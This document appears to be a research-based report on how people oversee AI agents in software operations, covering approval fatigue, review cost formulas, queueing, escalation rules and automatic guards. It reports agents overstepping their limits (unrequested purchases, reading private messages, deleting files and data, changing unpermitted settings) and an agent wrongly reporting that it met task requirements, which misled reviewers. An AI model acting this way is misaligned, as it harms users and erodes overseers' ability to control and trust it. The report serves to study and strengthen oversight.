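In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently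 delete an old work timesheet. Some approvals may reflect preference more than carelessness, since 30 of the 34 also let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

Such experiments are only a rough guide to what happens in an operations team. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of the three studies above tested on-call engineers approving repairs to a service they know. Those engineers have more expertise than Yan's participants and more at stake than Anthropic's testers, but they work at night and under pressure to end an outage.

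### What a high acceptance rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users approve requests by reflex. It also acknowledged that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case even careful reviewers would approve nearly all of them.

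The payment company can't tell from its approval log how many dangerous actions its engineers missed. Suppose its agents send 1,000 requests in a month and the engineers reject 30 of them, an acceptance rate of 97%. If only those 30 were dangerous, the engineers caught them all. But if the engineers caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, the rate in Anthropic's test, then about 220 were dangerous and about 190 of those went ahead.

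It could tell the careful engineers from the careless ones by adding 50 requests that it knew to be wrong. The careful engineers would reject all 50, and the careless ones would reject about seven.

The 97% acceptance rate also leaves out actions that never produced a request. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which amounts to approving almost anything.

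Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may pay more attention to plans than to commands because plans are fewer and easier to understand. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so this rate doesn't show that they notice dangerous plans.

Approval habits change with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in.

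That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting are weak evidence about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruption also can't stop a command that finishes in seconds, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and skipping their own review when they were short of time. The researchers warn against software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow, because it could treat approvals given out of tiredness as evidence of trust.

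### How many requests one person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar overload for decades, because their control systems can raise alarms faster than operators can respond. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Two widely used documents give limits for how many alarms an operator should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, the American standard, treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

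These limits come from industrial experience with alarms, and nobody has established equivalents for approval requests. An approval request probably takes more effort than an alarm, because the reviewer has to judge a proposal as well as notice a problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect, but at 10.8 minutes each, a person could complete only five or six tasks an hour.

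Coding agents easily exceed such limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents working with files, mentions users who faced hundreds of requests in a session and began approving everything automatically. Operations agents could generate even more requests. At 12 reviews an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to review the 30,000 antenna adjustments that T-Mobile's network made during a single storm.

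An average can also hide bursts of requests. A payment company whose agents average three requests an hour over a month is well within the limit. But if 20 requests arrive in the first ten minutes of an outage, its engineer is overloaded just when a wrong approval would do the most harm.

### The Amazon retail incident of March 2026

A person can also pass on an AI's mistake even when no one has asked them to approve anything. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices and account details. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes Amazon as saying that in one incident an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated wiki. In the quoted statement, Amazon doesn't identify which one, but says that none of the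 incidents involved AI-written code.

The agent only advised, so the engineer was the safeguard. The engineer's mistake looks like automation bias, but Amazon hasn't said what other evidence the engineer had. An engineer who read the same wiki page without an agent might have made the same mistake. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a retired system, which an agent's summary can leave out.

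Accounts of Amazon's response differ. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon told Fortune it was inaccurate to say that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both statements could be true, because the friction might mean slower releases or more automatic tests, or it might apply to all changes, with or without AI. Roytburg concludes that AI-assisted changes now get more scrutiny, which goes a little further than the quoted documents. After the Kiro incident, by contrast, Amazon publicly announced mandatory peer review.

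### Fewer requests that show more

The obvious remedy for tired reviewers is to ask them to approve actions less often. Anthropic did this with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach. Commands inside those limits need no approval. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

It is less clear whether people then review the remaining requests better. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that they should, but in Yan's experiment they didn't. Some participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They then received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. Yet they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3%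 in the other group. Perhaps they felt that their own rules already protected them. An 18-action day is also too short to tire anyone, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of fewer requests, which is less fatigue.

The evidence is better for changing what a request shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong unless the reviewer knows what the file contains. Half of the 960 requests were unsafe.

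| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

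Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The last step, stating the effect, appeared to prevent a few more mistakes and save some time. However, the adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so the true difference could be zero. Stating the effect also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either of the last two designs. Even with the best design, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of what they saw was malicious, which gave them reason to be suspicious, and engineers who see one bad request in a hundred may do worse.

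Many products still ask for approval without showing what the action will do. In 31 of the reports studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google requires any system its agents use to support a dry run, partly so that human reviewers can see the predicted outcome and blast radius. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can recover from the action.

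For the payment service, a request based on these findings would include the database's name, the exact restart command, and a prediction that the restart will irreversibly cut off, say, 140 payments in progress. It would also include any limit the company had set, such as no interruptions to payments without the duty manager's consent, and a link to the measurements behind the diagnosis. An engineer could compare the prediction with the limit in a few seconds.

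### Independent evidence, time to refuse and planted errors

A clear display can make people's reviews worse if it repeats the agent's mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong. Participants sometimes saw the agent's steps and screenshots, and sometimes saw an improved display that also listed each task requirement, with a green tick if the agent had met it.

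With the improved display, participants who spotted a wrong answer did so in an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This false reassurance is easy to understand, because the ticks followed the agent's own account of its work and appeared even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The exact numbers are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

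Reviewers therefore need evidence that doesn't pass through the agent. Hossain and colleagues took the facts for their display from a monitor that recorded the agent's actual commands and ignored its explanations, though in a separate test the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations. Google keeps the AI that writes code separate from the AI that writes its tests, so that one model's blind spots don't carry over to the other. But two agents that read the same outdated wiki would still give the same wrong advice. At the payment company, a graph of database load straight from the monitoring system would be a better second source than another agent's opinion, because it would show that the database was only busy.

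Extra evidence helps only people who have the time and knowledge to use it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that approving each command works for Claude Code only because most of its users are developers who can understand the commands. For office workers, the company relies on fixed limits instead. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports this, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

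There is hardly any experimental evidence on how authority to refuse affects review, because participants in all of these studies could say no without consequences for themselves. An engineer who rejects a repair while payments are failing may have to explain to a manager why the outage lasted another half hour, and nobody will know what the rejected repair would have done. A company can reduce this pressure by stating in advance that it will not blame engineers for reasonable refusals. It can also let a second person take over the incident while the first reads the proposal.

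Planting errors lets a company measure how many its own reviewers catch, and it may also keep them alert. Airport security services already project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags for both purposes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that increase. The sharp drop after a single correct task suggests that any alertness fades quickly, so a yearly test would measure a team's performance but do little to improve it.

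The planted request must be harmless if someone approves it. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the text on the screen. A company also needs a fair number of planted requests, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. Each one uses some of the reviewer's attention, and one that arrives during a real outage could delay a repair. The payment company would therefore do better to plant them on quiet afternoons, but the catch rate it measured then would probably be higher than the rate at two in the morning.

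### Reviewing designs and policies instead

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review to fail as AI multiplies the volume of code. So they want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead, and to agree on a detailed specification with the AI before it writes any code.

The rejection rate for Claude Code's plans gives this some support, since people seem to engage with proposals at that level. Yan's results are less encouraging, because participants who could decide in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and so still had to make most of the decisions one at a time. Engineers who write policies for a living may be more willing to decide in advance, but the choice is hard for them too, because a rule has to cover cases that nobody has seen yet.

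The main objection is that people judge designs well because they have worked on the details themselves. An engineer who writes a rule letting an agent clear the payment cache has to know that clearing it sends extra queries to the database, and engineers usually learn such things by watching them happen. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reject this objection. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, and they expect engineers to move to designing the limits within which agents operate.

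Their own design still depends on those skills because AI Operator passes the incidents it can't solve to engineers. As the agent improves, these incidents will become rarer and more unusual, and the engineers who receive them will have had less practice on ordinary ones, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. There is little evidence about agents specifically. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people, one of whom said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. No study has yet followed operations engineers for long enough to measure a decline.

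A company could accept Google's argument about volume and still protect against this by having engineers handle a share of routine incidents without the agent, or rehearse failures in a test system, as airline pilots do in simulators. Both take up engineers' time, which the agents were supposed to save.

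## What waiting for approval costs

While the payment company's agent waits for an engineer's approval at two in the morning, payments keep failing and customers keep leaving. Even if the engineer catches every bad repair, the delay can cost the company more than those repairs would have. Approval is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the delay, and a short formula shows when they would.

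### When review pays

The formula uses six quantities:

- p, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- q, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- L, the loss if a wrong action runs
- D, the loss per minute of waiting
- T, the number of minutes waited
- r, the cost of the reviewer's time

If the agent acts without approval, mistakes cost pL on average. With approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − q of the wrong actions, so mistakes cost only p(1 − q)L, but the company also pays DT for the wait and r for the reviewer. Approval pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

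p q L > D T + r

The left side is the average loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. For now, the formula leaves out good repairs that the reviewer rejects.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 5% of the agent's repairs are wrong and the engineer catches 60% of those. Suppose also that the outage costs $1,000 a minute, an answer takes 10 minutes, and the engineer's time costs $100. Each review then costs $10,100 and has a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6) of stopping a wrong repair. It saves money only if a wrong repair would cost more than $10,100 ÷ 0.03, or about $337,000.

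For a planned change that can wait at no cost, D is zero and the threshold falls to about $3,300. With the same reviewer and error rate, review is now worthwhile for changes that could do only a hundredth as much damage.

The payment company can sometimes turn an urgent decision into one that can wait. If it lets the agent clear the cache without asking, payments recover within minutes. An engineer can then review the restored cache limit at any time before the cache fills again, and the delay does almost no harm.

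The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, the threshold rises to about $1.5 million for the urgent repair and $14,700 for the planned change.

Few companies know what a minute of failure costs them, but they may not need to. If a wrong repair would simply prolong the outage by M minutes, then L equals D × M, and dividing the formula by D gives:

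p q M > T + r/D

With the same numbers, approval is worth the wait if a wrong repair would add more than 337 minutes, or about five and a half hours, to the outage. D hardly affects this threshold, because r/D is only a tenth of a minute. Harm that outlasts the outage, such as corrupted payment records, has to be added separately and can easily exceed the harm from the outage itself.

Recovery times vary enough between companies to change whether waiting for approval is worthwhile. In *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, a survey of software teams by Google's DORA research programme, about 21% of respondents said they generally restored service within an hour of a failed change, while about 43% needed more than a day. If wrong repairs take as long to recover from as failed changes, the fast group would lose more from a ten-minute wait than from an occasional wrong repair, while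 the slow group would do better to wait.

Judging by the same survey, a 5% error rate seems optimistic. Only 36% of respondents said that 8% or fewer of their changes degrade service and need fixing, and 38% said that more than 16% do. At a 16% error rate, the threshold for the urgent repair drops to about $105,000. The survey covers software changes in general, so an agent's repairs could have a higher or lower error rate.

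DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a sample calculation in which downtime costs $100,000 an hour and recovery takes four hours, so a failed change costs $400,000. During an outage, waiting for approval would cost about $1,667 a minute. With the earlier values for the other quantities, requiring approval for an urgent repair is worthwhile only if a failed change would cost more than about $559,000, so this company should let the agent act. For a planned change, the $400,000 loss is 120 times the threshold, so approval is worthwhile. DORA invented these figures for illustration, but they show that one company can reasonably require approval for planned changes and waive it for some emergencies.

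### Doubtful repairs and wrong rejections

The formula overstates the cost of waiting when the repair is doubtful, because nobody loses anything by waiting for a repair that wouldn't have worked. A more exact version multiplies DT by the chance that the repair is right. At 95%, this lowers the threshold only slightly, from $337,000 to $320,000. But if the agent is right half the time, the threshold falls to $17,000, partly because there are more mistakes to catch and partly because the delay costs half as much. The agent's doubtful proposals are therefore the best ones to send to an engineer.

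A company can also get p wrong, and that can make the reviewer worse. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on reviews of drafted client briefs, with a true error rate of 30%. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the experiment counted each undetected error as 600 minutes lost, which made an average loss of 135 minutes per draft. An approval screen that highlights the agent's excellent record could have a similar effect.

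Reviewers also reject good repairs. Let f be the chance that the engineer rejects a correct proposal, and C the cost of doing so, which is mostly the time until somebody finds another repair or reconsiders this one. The condition becomes:

p q L > D T + r + (1 − p) f C

Suppose the engineer rejects 10% of good repairs and each rejection prolongs the outage by half an hour, so C is $30,000. The extra term adds $2,850 to the cost of each review and raises the threshold from $337,000 to about $432,000. For a planned change, a wrong rejection might only lead to another round of review, so the term hardly matters.

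The term also shows why a high catch rate is not enough. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake but also block every good repair, which would raise the threshold to about $772,000.

Making reviewers more suspicious can still be worthwhile. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most informative display raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76%, but it also raised wrong rejections from about 8% to 14%, and reviewers took 17 seconds longer to decide. In the payment company's example, those results would lower the threshold from about $554,000 to $381,000, even after counting the extra rejections and reading time.

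### When requests have to queue

A ten-minute wait assumes that an engineer is free. Suppose one engineer takes five minutes per request on average and so can handle at most 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average, queueing theory gives the mean delay from request to answer as 60 ÷ (12 − λ) minutes, where λ is the number of requests per hour.

| Requests per hour | Mean total delay | Loss above which approving an urgent repair pays |
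|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | $337,000 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | $1.0 million |
| 11 | 60 minutes | $2.0 million |

Increasing requests from 10 to 11 an hour doubles the delay. Requests arrive at random, so they sometimes cluster, and a reviewer with a nearly full schedule has little spare time to catch up. If every review took exactly five minutes, the delay at 11 requests an hour would be about half as long, but it would still rise steeply as requests increased. At 12 an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

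When an engineer is busy, checking each request more carefully also delays the others. At ten requests an hour, an extra half minute on each raises the mean delay from 30 minutes to 66, while at six an hour it adds only about two minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect with a reviewer who chooses how long to check each piece of AI work, weighing the loss from a missed error against the extra waiting for other tasks. The best checking time therefore depends on both the request and how many others are waiting.

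The payment company could add a second reviewer, which would cut the mean delay at 11 requests an hour from 60 minutes to a little over six. It could also sort the queue at no cost. If two of the 11 requests are urgent repairs and the engineer always takes those first, after finishing any review already under way, the repairs wait 10.5 minutes on average and the nine planned changes wait 71. The approval threshold for an urgent repair then falls back to about $353,000, and the longer wait for planned changes does little harm.

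If a burst of 20 requests arrives at the start of an outage and a single engineer reviews them, the last one would wait about an hour and a half. Most of the harm from waiting may come from a few such bursts.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, requires companies to calculate these waits before they rely on approval. It treats approval as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action cheaply. The company then has to add reviewers, escalate fewer actions, forbid the action or treat an unanswered request as refused. The test suits actions already under way better than actions waiting for approval. For a pending repair, the relevant limit is how long the repair would stay useful, since clearing the cache is pointless once the payment program has crashed.

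None of these measures is enough if the number of requests keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, shows that with fixed reviewing capacity and a limited backlog, the share of work that humans review has to shrink as fast as the volume grows. It recommends an explicit cap on what each reviewer receives, so that reviews remain thorough. If the payment company's agents quadrupled their requests and its engineers were already fully occupied, three-quarters of the requests would have to go ahead, or be refused, without a human decision.

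*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes waited longer for review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company kept pace mostly by letting changes skip human review. The share of changes later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging, but a reversal is only a rough sign of a mistake, and the study covered code changes rather than repairs to a failing service.

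### An escalation rule that responds to workload

The agent should ask engineers for approval less often when they are busy, if waiting does more harm at those times. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models each task sent to a person as having a fixed cost and adding to a waiting cost that grows at least in proportion to the queue. A somewhat doubtful repair could then deserve a review when no other requests are waiting, but not when ten are ahead of it.

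Dai and colleagues built such a rule into their repair software. The software first discards any repair that exceeds a limit in its three-part risk score and picks the best of the rest. It then calculates the value of escalating:

τ = σ(w · φ + b₀)

Here φ contains measurements of how busy the on-call engineers are, how important the service is to the business, how severe the incident is, how certain the diagnosis is, and how central the service is to the rest of the system. The weights w set how much each measurement counts, b₀ is a constant, and σ again converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. An uncertain diagnosis or an important service raises the value of escalating, and busy engineers lower it. The agent acts only if its chosen repair has a higher value than escalating.

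In the paper's payment-service case, escalating to an engineer scored 0.38 and the gentler repair scored higher, so the software made the repair. A fixed threshold would have sent the whole case to an engineer. At $1,000 a minute, a ten-minute wait would have added $10,000 to the cost of an incident that lasted 52 seconds.

The software learns the weights from past decisions. An operator's failed repair counts in favor of escalating, and a successful one counts against it. The software therefore learns when repairs tend to fail, but not whether a second person would have done better. In terms of the formula, it learns about p but assumes a value for q.

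The researchers tested the method on Train Ticket, a practice system for booking train tickets, made up of 41 services. They caused 11 types of failure, including memory shortages, lost network packets and wrong clocks, and tried repairs on isolated copies of the system. This gave them 8,320 decision records from 1,664 incidents, most of which they used for training.

| Method | Decisions that led to a failed or harmful repair | Decisions sent to a person | Incidents resolved |
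|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no risk check | 21.4% | 0% | 72.4% |
| Fixed runbook | 18.3% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Their method with a fixed escalation threshold | 12.4% | 43.8% | 77.9% |
| Their full method | 11.2% | 36.5% | 78.6% |

The adjustable rule did better than the fixed one on every measure while asking people less often. Most of the full method's improvement over the runbook may come from acting less often, with little from choosing better. The failure rate is a share of all decisions, including those sent to a person, which can't count as failed automatic repairs. If the runbook had handed over 36.5% of its decisions at random, its failure rate would have fallen from 18.3% to about 11.6%, almost the same as the full method's.

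A fairer test compares methods that escalate equally often. When Dai and colleagues adjusted each method to send about 34% of decisions to people, theirs had a failure rate of 11.4%, compared with 14.1% for the fixed threshold and 13.8% for the best of the other learned methods. This is reasonable evidence that their rule picks better cases to escalate than those methods do.

The share of incidents resolved partly measures how much work the software leaves to people, because an incident that a person resolves after an escalation counts as a success for the software. When the researchers made the software more cautious, it escalated 48.2% of decisions and the share of incidents resolved rose to 80.3%. When they made it less cautious, it escalated 18.4% of decisions and the share fell to 76.8%.

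The experiment used a simulated operator instead of real engineers. To produce the training records, the operator chose mostly suitable repairs, tried others at random a quarter of the time, and escalated more often when it was busy and the diagnosis was uncertain. The experiment also appears to leave out realistic waiting times. The mean recovery time was 126 seconds, but if 36.5% of the decisions had each waited ten minutes for an engineer, the waiting alone would have averaged 219 seconds across all decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the escalations were worth the delay.

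The software also exceeded its limit for failed repairs. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 10% and got 11.2%. With a stricter limit of 5%, they got 7.8%. They describe the limit as a hard requirement but concede that their method doesn't formally guarantee it, since past records may not cover every situation that arises. A company that needed to stay below 10% would have to set a lower limit and accept more escalations.

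The software's behaviour under heavy load is harder to judge, because Dai and colleagues don't report how often repairs failed in busy periods. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how busy the engineers are, the software escalated 27.8% of decisions at 0.5 but only 2.8% at 0.8. The fixed threshold's rate also fell, from 37.1% to 7.2%. Fewer requests make sense when each one waits longer, but engineers are often busy because of a large outage, when a wrong repair could do the most harm. The limits on risk still apply then, so the software would reject a repair it rated as irreversible. But if no other repair passed, the agent would have to wait or hand the decision to an already overloaded engineer.

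### Saving time while people still decide

Removing the approval step is one way to shorten an outage, but often not the most effective one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reported that at Google, AI-written hypotheses cut time to mitigate by 10% and investigation dashboards cut it by about 44%, while people still made the decisions. The dashboards run more than a hundred specialised troubleshooting programs side by side.

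If an incident at the payment company normally takes 60 minutes, including a ten-minute wait for approval, letting the agent act without approval would save at most ten minutes. Shortening the incident by 10% with an engineer still in charge would save six minutes, and shortening it by 44% would save about 26. The 44% figure is less certain because the dashboards may support the incidents that Google's engineers understand best. Half that reduction would still save about 13 minutes, more than removing the approval step.

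The tools also add a delay. The Google system that adds context to alerts holds each one for about two minutes before an engineer sees it. Its makers keep to that limit because any delay in ending an incident is costly. At $1,000 a minute, the hold costs about $2,000, so the added context has to save the engineer more than two minutes to be worthwhile.

A company can also shorten the approval wait without rushing the reviewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers typically decided in well under a minute. An on-call engineer may need longer, but much of a ten-minute wait at night is probably spent waking somebody up and getting them to a computer. If the agent paged the engineer when it started investigating, the engineer could be ready when the proposal arrived. Amazon's Kiro team had an agent that took more than 13 minutes to post a diagnosis, which would give most people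 enough time to get up. Cutting the wait from ten minutes to one would lower the payment company's threshold from $337,000 to about $37,000, but the company would wake engineers for some incidents that the agent could have handled alone.

### Research on external change approval

The best-known evidence on planned changes, where a delay does less obvious harm, comes from surveys that began long before AI agents. The surveys examined external approval, in which a senior manager or a committee outside the team must accept a change.

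Forsgren, Kim and Humble analysed surveys from 2014 to 2017 in their book *Accelerate* (2018). *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, by Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes, quotes the book's finding that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams that required approval only for high-risk changes performed neither significantly better nor worse, while teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

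DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* similarly found that respondents whose organisations required formal external approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It again found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Teams that clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so confusion about the process may explain part of the link between approval and low performance.

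DORA also found support for one explanation of why extra approvals might not help. If each approval takes a week, engineers save up their changes and release them together, so a slow approval process can make each release riskier. If every change has a 5% chance of being wrong, a release of 20 changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake.

These surveys can't prove that external approval causes poor performance. Companies with fragile systems may add approvals because they have had failures. DORA's performance groups also depend partly on speed, so a process that adds a week will lower a team's rating even if it does no other harm. The lack of a link between external approval and failure rates is more informative, because preventing failures is the main purpose of approval. If committees caught many bad changes and had no harmful side effects, their companies should have had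 fewer failures, unless those companies were making riskier changes.

The results also apply more to some approval steps for agents than to others. A weekly board that approved an agent's configuration changes would closely resemble the committee approval that DORA advises against. An on-call engineer who approves a repair to their own service is more like a colleague reviewing a change, which DORA recommends.

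DORA (2024) later found that a 25% increase in AI adoption in software development was associated with 3.1% faster code review and 1.3% faster approval, but also with less stable releases. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with more output and, again, less stability. DORA's 2026 report partly attributes the instability to the volume of AI-written code, which can overwhelm manual review. Companies may therefore need more review, although fast delivery and stable systems can go together. Nearly 40% of respondents in 2025 belonged to groups that had both, and DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. This doesn't show that a struggling company would become more stable by removing its approvals.

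The guidance in DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still rests on the 2019 findings. It recommends review by colleagues, supported by automatic tests, with extra scrutiny for changes flagged early as high-risk. It also recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergencies, so that engineers don't need a separate route with fewer checks. To check whether they have achieved this, companies should measure how long changes wait for approval, and can break the figures down by level of risk. The payment company could replace the invented ten minutes in its calculation with those figures.

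## Automatic checks and undo

The payment company could avoid many of its ten-minute waits if software did part of the engineer's checking and could reverse a repair that went wrong. A policy filter can reject a proposal before an engineer sees it, and the company can test a proposal in a copy of the system to see what it would do. If the action goes ahead, the company can release it in stages, monitor its effects and roll it back automatically. Companies can use these controls alongside human approval or in place of it.

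### Policy filters

A policy filter checks each proposed action against written rules and rejects forbidden ones without needing an engineer to refuse them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives an example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The rule applies only to agents and stops them from creating, changing or deleting anything in the areas that hold Kubernetes' own control programs or the agents themselves. An agent therefore can't loosen its own restrictions.

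A recent benchmark suggests how much a filter could catch. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on repairing 20 faults in test copies of a chat service, an online shop and a business-management system. In 448 of 1,948 failed attempts, the agent changed a setting in a way the task didn't permit. Of the 439 such attempts with detailed records, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one at fault in 261, and changed the right setting but went past the allowed limit in 57.

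A filter with the right list of settings and limits would have blocked all of these changes. But the researchers had created the faults, so they knew which settings each repair needed. The payment company wouldn't know that at two in the morning, so it would have to write broader rules, which would let more mistakes through.

### GuardedAct's trials in a sandbox

An action can also be the wrong repair even if it breaks no rules. Fu and colleagues cite another benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. A dry run may not reveal the mistake, but testing the repair in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, can give an estimate of how customers' requests would fare afterward.

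Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a sandbox system called GuardedAct. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types: restart a service, drain it, shift its traffic, limit its requests or roll back its configuration. The sandbox contains a simple stand-in for each service. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius of repair a is then:

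B(a) = Σₛ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers every service s within three steps of the target. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded.

Suppose the agent proposes restarting the payment company's database. In the simulation, the database (weight 0.5) is degraded for 24 seconds, the payment service (weight 0.8) for 30 seconds and the checkout page (weight 1.0) for 24 seconds. The blast radius is the sum of each weight multiplied by the minutes degraded, or 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 1.0.

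A gate then calculates the "rollback confidence":

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r measures how easily engineers can undo each type of repair. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for configuration rollbacks, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for restarts. They based these values on only 30 past recoveries. A repair runs automatically if its score is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person.

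If the database restart has the largest blast radius, it scores 0.10 and goes to an engineer. Restarting the payment program, with a blast radius of 0.4, scores 0.64 and runs. But if the agent had not proposed the database restart, the payment restart would have had the largest blast radius and scored 0.10. A repair can therefore pass because the agent also proposed one with a larger blast radius. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so it passes however much harm the sandbox predicts. A company could fix the first problem by dividing the blast radius by a fixed maximum, and the second by adding a separate limit on blast radius.

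The researchers tested GuardedAct on a practice social network with 30 running components. They caused each of five kinds of fault 100 times: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a bad setting and an unsteady network connection.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Model limited to five repair types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
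| Healthy services harmed by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
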